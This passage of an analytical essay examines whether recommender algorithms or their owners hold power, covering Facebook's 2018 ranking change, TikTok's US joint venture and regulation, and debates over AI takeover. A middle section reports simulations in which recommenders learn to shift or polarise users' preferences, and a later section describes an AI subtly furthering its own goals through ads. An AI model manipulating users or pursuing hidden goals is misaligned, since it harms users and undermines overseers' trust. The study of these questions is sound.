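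Neither report measured what the ranking contributed. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hateful posts because such posts drew engagement, and that this had contributed substantially to the atrocities. It based this argument on interviews with Rohingya survivors, the volume of hateful posts, and internal documents about how the ranking worked.

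In Myanmar, the algorithm's effect is hard to separate from other causes. The army spread propaganda through fake accounts and pages about celebrities. Facebook employed very few people who could read Burmese, so posts that broke its rules stayed up. Violence against the Rohingya also long predates the feed. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, attacks drove about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya. A chronological feed with the same users, propaganda and shortage of moderators would still have shown people many hateful posts.

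The closest statistical evidence comes from Germany, where the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts increased on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used it. The link disappeared during local internet outages and disruptions to Facebook. The study supports the claim that hatred on a social network can lead to violence offline, but it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the posts, because an outage removes both. To estimate how much the algorithm contributed to the violence in Myanmar, researchers would need records of how many people saw each hateful post because Facebook had promoted it, and how many would have seen it anyway.

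## Whether the power belongs to the system or its owners

When Facebook changed its feed's weights in 2018, political parties in several countries told the company they had changed their posts to match. The power behind that effect could belong to the ranking software, to the people who run Facebook, or to the governments that let them run it. Four tests help to decide:

1. Who sets the system's goal?
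2. Who can change or stop the system?
3. Who receives the gains?
4. Whose purposes do the results serve?

A recommender has power of its own only to the extent that it sets its own targets, keeps the profits and spends them on its own projects, and nobody can remove it. A shop manager in that position would hold the power even if someone else legally owned the shop.

### Who sets the goal

Mark Zuckerberg announced the 2018 change himself, writing in a post, "I'm changing the goal I give our product teams" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). The old goal was to help people find relevant content, and the new one was to help them have more "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and presented this as good for them.

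Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. CNN's Rachel Metz dates the plan for a new metric to December 2017, weeks before the announcement.

Employees chose the metric's values: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. The metric also multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes scored 100, while a post with 10 likes and four significant comments scored 130.

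Zuckerberg did not need shareholders' approval, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, he has about 14 percent of the shares but about 61 percent of the votes. The Justice Department's 2026 legal opinion *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* uses him as its example of someone people call a company's owner because he controls it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet.

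### Who can change or stop the system

Meta's executives have changed course on how its platforms treat political posts. Facebook began showing fewer of them in 2021, after users said in surveys that they saw too many. In 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts that users did not follow, unless they opted in. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta said it would bring such posts back and end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, wrote that the earlier reduction had been "a pretty blunt approach". Executives made the decision, but it is not possible to tell from the announcement how much they were responding to users' wishes and how much to the new administration.

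Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, reportedly intervened to get his own posts more views. In February 2023, one of his posts about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. The newsletter Platformer, citing employees and internal messages, reported that about 80 engineers then worked on the problem and that Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000.

Evidence of a later boost is weaker. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found in a 2024 working paper that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent from mid-July that year, and that engagement with his posts grew more than engagement with those of other prominent accounts. But the rise began on the day of the assassination attempt on Trump, when Musk also endorsed him, so interest in Musk would probably have grown anyway.

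Owners can change a ranking, but they may lose engagement. Facebook's data scientists warned that the 2018 ranking change was having "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. One remedy was to remove a boost for posts that people were likely to pass along in long chains of reshares. In early tests on civic and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed the boost for those subjects in spring 2020.

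When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing but not to a launch that would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. He had set that goal in 2018, and it had become the standard for judging repairs to it. More than a year later, Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Hagey and Horwitz quote the head of feed ranking as saying the downsides of engagement measures for such posts had come to outweigh the benefits.

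The executives refused changes partly for reasons other than engagement. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports that they had weakened or blocked earlier proposals, and that Kaplan had called attempts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic".

Turning the ranking off would reduce use far more. Use of Facebook dropped at once wherever the company disabled ranking, according to a 2018 internal presentation described in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin. The chronological feeds in the 2020 election experiments also reduced use. If only one firm gave up ranking, much of the lost use would probably go to rivals that kept it.

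People outside the firm can also intervene. Apple changed the iPhone's rules, which reduced the data available to Meta's ad system. Governments can go further and ban an app altogether.

### TikTok's new owners

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. The law also ruled out any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and a joint venture took over those operations in January 2026.

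The sale divided the business. The table combines ownership figures from DW with the division of duties in Silver Lake's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The entry on intellectual property comes from Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

| Part of TikTok in the United States | Who holds it |
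|---|---|
| Shares in the joint venture | New investors 50%, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors 30.1%, ByteDance 19.9% |
| Intellectual property in the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the venture |
| Retraining the algorithm, and content moderation | The joint venture |
| Computers that hold the algorithm and user data | Oracle, which also owns 15% of the venture |
| Advertising, marketing and e-commerce | US units of TikTok's global business |

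China could have blocked an outright sale of the algorithm. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed permission to transfer it. Trump later thanked Chinese leader Xi Jinping for helping to make the deal possible, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026). The deal closely resembles a plan that ByteDance had proposed years earlier, as Gordon (2026) observed in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*.

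American officials disagree about whether TikTok's algorithm has really changed hands. The Justice Department concluded in July 2026 that ByteDance no longer develops the American app, because the joint venture is retraining the app's most important component. The department relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. The White House lifted its ban on using TikTok on government devices the following month.

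Senator Edward Markey (2026) argued in May that licensing the algorithm was the kind of relationship the law prohibited. He cited an estimate that checking TikTok's two billion lines of code would take three years, and asked whether the venture would retrain all of the recommender or only parts.

Retraining changes what a model has learned without necessarily changing what it is designed to maximize. If ByteDance's code weights watch time heavily, a model retrained on American data will recommend whatever keeps Americans watching. The venture could choose different weights, but its announcement does not mention any. Congress was able to push a recommender's owner to the point of selling, but it has had less success separating the recommender from the company that built it.

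### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets firms keep control of their ranking systems but regulates how they use them. Large platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, assess the risks they create and offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user. They may not use profiling to target ads at children. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue.

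The EU's Digital Services Act has had a modest effect on ranking so far. The European Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned paid verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data rather than ranking. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommender. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

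A Dutch case shows how a firm can keep most of its control while offering the required choice. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed not based on profiling, but returned them to the recommended feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep the feed each user had chosen.

China's rules, in force since March 2022, also cover what a recommender should promote, requiring firms to uphold "mainstream values". Firms must also let people turn off personalised recommendations, avoid models that encourage addiction and register algorithms that could influence public opinion. According to Legis1, a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1 percent of a Douyin company within ByteDance and has a seat on its board.

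The state had power over ByteDance even before those rules existed. In 2018 regulators closed Neihan Duanzi, the company's popular joke app. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, apologised publicly for content that conflicted with socialist values and promised to expand his team of censors from 6,000 to 10,000. The regulators objected to what the recommender had successfully spread, so a better recommender would not have helped him.

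### Lawsuits over harm to young users

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people suing over harm to children have challenged the design of the apps instead. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

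Meta's much larger settlement with the states came in August, eight days after a trial began in California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the proposed terms, which needed a court's approval. For users under 18, Meta agreed to:

- limit use to two hours a day by default
- block its apps between midnight and 6 a.m. by default
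- hide the number of likes
- offer a feed that is not personalised

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night-time block. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block grows to nine hours. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to join, saying the measures would be truly effective only if they did. The request is partly about safety, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, but shared limits would also keep Meta from losing those users to its rivals.

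The personalised feed remains the default for teenagers, and evidence from search engines suggests that many people never change a default setting. The Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the terms leave Meta's advertising business unchanged. It calculates that paying $17 billion over ten years would cost Meta about ten days' profit a year. The payments look larger in the short run. Gerut reported that Meta recorded a $10 billion charge in the third quarter, which cut its operating income from $22.9 billion to $13 billion.

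Florida and New Mexico stayed out of Meta's settlement with other states, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) explained that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts were also unaffected. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta settled with a teenager in October, in the middle of another trial.

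These cases show that courts and governments can change the product. They are less useful for measuring the harm done by ranking, because they also concern notifications, filters, like counts and what the companies told the public.

### Who receives the gains

The model owns nothing and receives none of the revenue it generates. Meta's profits belong to its shareholders, and Zuckerberg is entitled to about 14 percent of any dividend, although he has most of the votes. Some of the value goes to people outside these companies, including advertisers who get more from a click than they pay for it and creators who receive part of YouTube's advertising revenue.

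Control of a recommender and the income from it can also belong to different companies. The new joint venture decides how to train TikTok's American feed, while ByteDance's side of the business sells the ads that appear in it.

Executives, not the recommender, decide whether a firm spends its profits on more chips and a larger model, though the recommender arguably gains when they do. They can also give the money or the next data centre to another project. Meta is now moving money from its virtual-reality business into AI, Gerut reported, and its largest new models are general ones that compete with chatbots.

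### Whose purposes the results serve

The 2018 change served Facebook's business purpose better than its announced purpose. In tests that August, time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Many users told Facebook's researchers that the quality of their feeds had fallen. People found posts from close friends more meaningful, but the data scientists thought the harm from emphasizing comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

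Heavy use does not prove that an app serves its users' purposes either. In a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others at their university stayed. They then asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, for nearly everyone to leave together. They carried out some of the choices, so students had reason to answer honestly.

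| App | Average payment needed to leave alone | Average amount students would pay for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

The average TikTok user valued access at $59 but would have paid $28 to live on a campus without it. Both answers make sense if being the only person without TikTok means missing jokes, news and invitations. Each student stays because the others do, so an owner can keep an audience that would rather the product did not exist. The same pressure limits what one well-meaning owner could achieve, since users might move to another app that their friends used.

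The students' answers are about whole apps, so they don't separate the effect of the recommender from the effect of the friends and trends people find there. The answers may also not apply to older users, who may depend less on what their peers are watching.

### Whether a recommender could have ends of its own

So far, people have set the goals. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender rewarded for each click could learn to make people's tastes more predictable, even if no one intended it to.

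Suppose a viewer clicks on 10 percent of whatever a recommender suggests, which gives 10 clicks in 100 suggestions. The recommender could instead start with 20 conspiracy videos. The viewer clicks on only 5 percent of those, but becomes so interested in the subject that they click on 15 percent of the next 80:

(20 × 5%) + (80 × 15%) = 13 clicks

A model trained to get the next click would never show those first 20 videos, because each is less likely to be clicked than the alternative. A model trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks could discover the sequence by trial and error, without any concept of a conspiracy or desire to change anyone.

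In a 2021 paper, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a simulated news recommender that learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations so that later ones catering to that polarisation would be more successful. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) also found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement could shift simulated users' preferences in undesirable ways. They proposed estimating such shifts before release and penalising a recommender for moving people too far from a baseline its designers considered safe.

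David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) showed that a model designed to consider only immediate rewards might still change its users in ways that make later rewards easier to earn. In their simulations, an outer process trained several models side by side and copied those that had done best over time, which could favour models that changed users in this way. A firm that runs A/B tests for weeks and keeps the winner does something similar. The researchers could reduce the effect by regularly swapping the models between groups of users, so that no model benefited from changes it had caused.

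These simulations show that a recommender can learn to steer people if their tastes respond in the way the researchers assumed, but not that real tastes respond that way or that a deployed system has learned to do this.

Some deployed systems do have an incentive to change users' interests or opinions. The New York Times reported in 2019 that YouTube had introduced a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to increase viewing over the long term. Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, told a conference that it could lead users "toward a different state" and had increased video views by nearly 1 percent. Such a change could equally mean introducing a cookery fan to gardening or making someone's opinions more extreme.

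Findings from real platforms are mixed. Spotify's personalised podcast recommendations narrowed what people listened to, but the effect shrank quickly after the experiment ended, while Netflix's newer recommender appears to spread viewing more widely. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts copy real people's YouTube histories and then follow only the recommendations. Accounts that copied heavy viewers of partisan videos were led to less partisan material than those viewers went on to choose themselves.

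None of this research tested whether a recommender had learned to change people's tastes because doing so increased its reward. A firm could test this by training one system for long-term reward and another for the next click, then giving each to a different group of users. It would have to measure users' tastes outside the feed, since what they watch inside it depends on what each system offers.

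### The firm and its algorithm as one agent

Perhaps the independent agent is the company that runs the software, rather than the software itself. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have aims and beliefs that differ from those of its members. The novelist Charles Stross made a similar point in 2017 when he called companies "slow AI".

At a social media firm, managers might approve hundreds of small ranking changes because each one won its A/B test. Together, those changes could produce a feed that rewards behaviour no employee would have chosen to reward.

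Facebook's records partly support this account. One data scientist wrote that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined" before the 2018 change. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. Improving the platform's predictions did not teach employees how politicians would respond.

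But people repeatedly changed what these systems did. Zuckerberg gave Facebook's recommender a new goal in 2018 and declined to extend a fix in 2020, and Meta's executives reduced political posts and later restored them. If the reports are right, Musk had engineers promote his own posts within days of a disappointing result. None of them foresaw every consequence, but they still made the decisions. No recommender is known to have prevented its owner from making such a change.

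Competition puts pressure on these decisions but does not make them inevitable. Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, yet he remained in charge. Zuckerberg could also have accepted lower engagement in 2020, because other shareholders lacked the votes to remove him. A chief executive whom shareholders could replace would have had much less freedom to do so.

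## Whether the case counts against the optimistic reading

According to the optimistic reading, the record of narrow systems suggests that greater intelligence need not bring decisive power. No recommender has taken power from its owner, but the claim is about more than whether machines turn on their owners. Its defenders give different reasons for it, and the history of recommenders weakens some of those reasons more than others.

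### Versions of the optimistic reading

The simplest version comes from chess. Sanders (2023), in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, argued that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, could beat all the world's grandmasters working together but could not win from a bad enough start. The post put AlphaZero at about 3500 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two ratings:

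expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 0.3 percent against AlphaZero. Sanders estimates that starting without a queen would cut the program's effective rating to about 1500, so the grandmaster should score 99.7 percent. This estimate probably understates what training can do. Volunteers have since trained a version of Leela, an open-source program with a similar design, to play without its queen, and it beats many experienced players in fast games.

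In a comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in richer domains. He argued that a superintelligence could not beat a short program at noughts and crosses, but today's Russia could easily conquer the eleventh-century world with tanks. Another reader replied that 200 people with modern knowledge and no equipment might not conquer anyone. Russia's advantage includes factories and fuel, so the example doesn't separate intelligence from other assets.

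Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that more capability leads to more power. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think that depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many limits on AI systems lie outside the systems, so the systems cannot remove them by improving their own design. Apple's tracking rule limited Meta's ad models in this way.

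Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use, so better AI can improve human performance too. The advertising experiments are consistent with their prediction about persuasion, since the median Facebook campaign raised purchases and other final steps by only 5 percent. But the platforms still became rich, so weak persuasion did not prevent them from gaining power.

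Recommenders fit less well with another part of the argument, that people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, less than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. A feed avoids this delay because the firm that owns the model also owns the platform where people use it. Its engineers can roll out a new ranking to hundreds of millions of people, who don't have to learn anything or decide to adopt it.

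Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, base their optimism on the limits of planning. Better analysis improves a weather forecast for tomorrow far more than one for next month, and they expect the same of business and politics. AI should therefore help most with work that people can judge soon after it is done, such as engineering. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers.

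Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above but earned a third as much. They argue that if the ability these tests measure were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. However, the Swedish scale runs only from 1 to 9, so even a group in which everyone got top marks would average just two standard deviations above. The scores show that the cleverest people don't usually run companies, but not what an ability far beyond the human range would do.

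Recommenders fit this version of the optimistic reading well. They predict responses over seconds or weeks, while people such as Mark Zuckerberg decide what to buy and which goals to set. YouTube's recommender for long-term viewing has a longer time horizon, but nothing suggests that it plans a business.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that human power comes from individual intelligence at all. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American benefits from other people's accumulated knowledge and can trade with millions of people. By Grace's figures, an IQ of 130 today is associated with only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra income.

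Grace separates two claims. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain more. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will tend to gain control, even from someone with more money and allies. The advertising business supports the first claim, because a 1 percent improvement in prediction is worth billions to Meta and very little to a start-up. It provides much less evidence about the second.

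Grace also describes a future in which AI has little room to improve on human performance, so that "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses". She guesses that there is a lot of room, but calls the question open. The history of online ads partly fits this scenario. Reportedly, 44 percent of the people who saw one of the first banner ads in 1994 clicked on it, a rate that no ordinary campaign approaches now. People's resistance made each ad less effective, but it didn't reduce the platforms' income. Spending on online ads kept rising because each advertiser was competing with others for the same customers and risked losing them by stopping.

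Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers Grace's points, or that a slightly different argument for AI risk avoids them. Grace herself considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

The latest statement of Narayanan and Kapoor's position does not depend on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, and they want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on well-behaved models. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading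 AI agents produced in their first tests. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the earlier guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### The objection from click prediction

Google began ranking ads by predicted clicks in the early 2000s. Within two decades, Google and Facebook were among the most valuable companies in the world. Both earned most of their revenue from ads chosen this way, by systems that could not hold a conversation or make a plan.

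On this view, chess programs gained no power because winning at chess doesn't confer any, whereas every company, political party and government wants people's attention and spending. The owners of a system that can influence what people look at and buy, even slightly, can sell that influence to all of them. The system can do this by making billions of fairly good predictions a day, without understanding anyone better than their spouse does. If software this limited could do so much for its owners, a system that also understood law, finance and politics should be able to do far more.

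Defenders of the optimistic reading can reply that the software needed other assets, that the power went to people, or that the software never tried to gain any.

### Whether the algorithm needed other assets

ByteDance has sold its recommendation technology to other companies since 2021 through a division called BytePlus. One early customer was Goat, an American marketplace for trainers. None of the customers has become another TikTok. This is an imperfect test because the version on sale may be weaker than TikTok's own, and a shoe marketplace has less use for it than a video app does. But the result fits the evidence from Google and Meta, where defaults, friend networks and money explain much of the companies' success.

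The reply applies less well to future systems than to past ones, because a more general system might acquire the missing assets. ByteDance found TikTok's first American audience by buying Musical.ly and spending heavily on ads. An AI agent that could negotiate, raise money and run an advertising campaign might do the same for its owner, or for itself if the law or a cooperative human let it hold property.

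Some assets, such as a large base of active users, are hard to buy at any price. Google could not persuade people to switch to Google+ to keep up with their friends. A very capable AI system would face the same difficulty if it needed a billion people to change their habits, and the delay would give rivals and governments time to respond.

People may also hand over the assets because they profit from doing so. Many advertisers, for example, let platforms set their bids because the reported cost per purchase looked good. Grace points out that people could refuse to give AI systems money, rights or positions of trust. But each advertiser decided for itself, and nobody had to decide whether advertisers as a whole should give up control.

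### Whether it matters that people got the power

People set the recommenders' goals, keep the profits and can switch the systems off. Grace expects the same of more advanced systems, at least at first, since their owners would sell the systems' work and keep the proceeds.

This is a good reply to someone who fears that a machine will take over, but it doesn't justify doubting that superior ability brings power, because the ability did bring power to humans. A small group of people with sole control of a much more general system might gain decisive power over everyone else, even if the system gained none for itself.

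Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate, and that brilliant individuals often lack both. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat others through ordinary competition, rather than one AI to outwit everyone. Click prediction helped Google and Meta compete in much this way.

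A more general system might keep some of its owners' gains in power for itself. In one of Grace's examples, an AI that writes advertisements does its job but words them so that they also slightly further its own goals. Owners might also let a system make strategic decisions if firms that did so earned more. Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would blindly trust an AI's long-term strategy, since even a human chief executive's performance is hard to judge. Advertisers' experience suggests that people trust a system sooner when they can quickly see its results as a number, whether or not that number measures the right thing.

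### Whether it matters that the systems never sought power

A click predictor has no plans for its future, so its failure to seize control of Google is almost no evidence about a system that aimed to do so. The safeguards against such a system may be strong or weak, because a click predictor doesn't test them.

Many useful systems may never seek power. Barak and Edelman argue that a model trained to do well on each separate task has no incentive to sacrifice performance on one task for a later gain, and that firms could get most of AI's benefits from such models. Simulations of recommenders show how this argument could fail, since training for long-term engagement can reward a system for changing its users. Even then, the system would be seeking more clicks rather than control of a company.

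A system can also gain influence without seeking it. Suppose a firm tests two ranking models each month, keeps the one that earns more and spends part of the extra income on a larger successor. After ten years the model decides much more of what people see and uses far more computers, although no version aimed at either. The firm's managers could stop in any month, but they would have to give up revenue to do so.

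### How far the case should change anyone's mind

The effect on the optimistic reading depends on which version one holds. Let the outcome be that narrow prediction does much of the work of building a dominant firm within two decades. Consider a rival view, that superior ability usually brings power, and suppose it gave this outcome a 90 percent chance. Someone who began with even odds between that view and an optimistic one should then believe the rival with probability:

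probability of rival = rival's chance ÷ (rival's chance + optimistic view's chance)

The percentages in the table are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Optimistic view | Chance it gave the outcome | Rival's chance | Probability of the rival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior ability never brings power | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| Superior ability brings power only with complementary assets | 70% | 90% | 56% |

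The case nearly refutes the first view but hardly affects the second, which also implied that firms with users, data and capital would profit from better prediction. Narayanan, Kapoor, Barak, Edelman and Grace all hold something closer to the second view. The objection is stronger against anyone who generalizes from chess and Go alone.

The calculation also assumes that prediction accounted for much of the success, which is uncertain. If someone is only 60 percent sure of that, the rival's probability rises to about 61 percent against the first view and falls to about 44 percent against the second. How much of Google's success came from ad prediction rather than defaults therefore matters more here than the choice between 90 and 80 percent.

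### Good systems that made nobody powerful

Google and Meta come to mind because they succeeded, and many firms with good prediction did not become powerful:

- The winners of the Netflix Prize had the best film-rating predictor of their time and the right to license it. They won $1 million and professional recognition.
- Criteo, a French company, specialises in predicting which ads will lead to sales, and researchers have long used its click data to test their models. It has remained far smaller than the big platforms. In 2017 it warned that Apple's new limits on tracking in the Safari browser would cut its revenue for the following year by about a fifth from its earlier plan.
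- Rocket Fuel, an American firm that promoted its use of AI to target ads, was worth about $2 billion soon after it went public in 2013. Another ad company bought it four years later for less than $150 million.
- Instagram's founders launched Artifact, a news app built around a recommender, in 2023. They announced a year later that they would close it because the market was too small, and Yahoo bought the technology.

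Nobody has compared all of these systems on the same task, so some may have been worse than Google's or Meta's. Still, they show why one famous success is weak evidence. Suppose 100 firms build excellent predictors and each has a 2 percent chance of becoming dominant. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 percent

If each had a 20 percent chance, at least one success would be almost certain. Learning only that somebody succeeded would therefore raise the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to about 54 percent. Telling the two figures apart would require counting the failures as well.

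The optimistic reading also has a selection problem. Researchers chose chess and Go because the rules are clear and progress is easy to measure, and nobody expected the winner to gain a market. A fairer sample would cover every narrow system that clearly beat people, including those in finance. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which traded on statistical predictions, reportedly returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. The fund made its owners extremely rich but didn't give them a market position like the one better prediction helped Google gain. They kept it fairly small, partly because larger trades would have moved the prices they were trying to exploit.

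### Warnings that need no machine takeover

Some writers on AI risk worry more about people gradually losing power than about a machine seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose much of their bargaining power, even if every system does what its owner wants. The losses can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need many workers might use their wealth to get laws passed that protect them from voters.

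Recommenders are an early and incomplete example. They have taken over many choices from editors, but people still make most of the videos, watch them and buy the advertised goods. A platform that treats its creators badly risks losing them to a rival. If it could generate equally popular videos itself, it would have less reason to keep them. It would still need viewers with money to spend, unless AI agents did much of the buying too.

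The main weakness of this argument is that people might use their remaining power to stop the process. Courts and legislatures have forced changes on Meta and TikTok, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society has many opportunities to intervene. But those changes came after years of complaints, and from governments that still depended on voters.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a related warning in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, so goals that are hard to measure may lose out. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Christiano expects people to notice some of the damage and improve the measures, but fears they will eventually fail to keep up with systems that are very good at producing favourable numbers.

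Facebook's 2018 ranking change supports Christiano's claim that measurable goals crowd out others, because comments and reshares proved a poor measure of meaningful contact. The case does not yet support his fear that people will lose the ability to correct such problems, because Facebook's own data scientists noticed this one and the company later gave comments and reshares less weight for political posts.

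The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to doubt that narrow systems could take this process to its end. *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) distinguishes systems trained separately for each task from systems that can apply what they have learned to unfamiliar tasks. The first kind needs a great deal of practice at the task itself. That practice is available for ranking ads but not for running a company, where decisions take years to play out and nobody can repeat them thousands of times. Facebook, for example, could test a ranking change on millions of people within weeks, but it had only one chance to buy Instagram. Ngo therefore sees the greater danger in systems that can apply their learning to new tasks.
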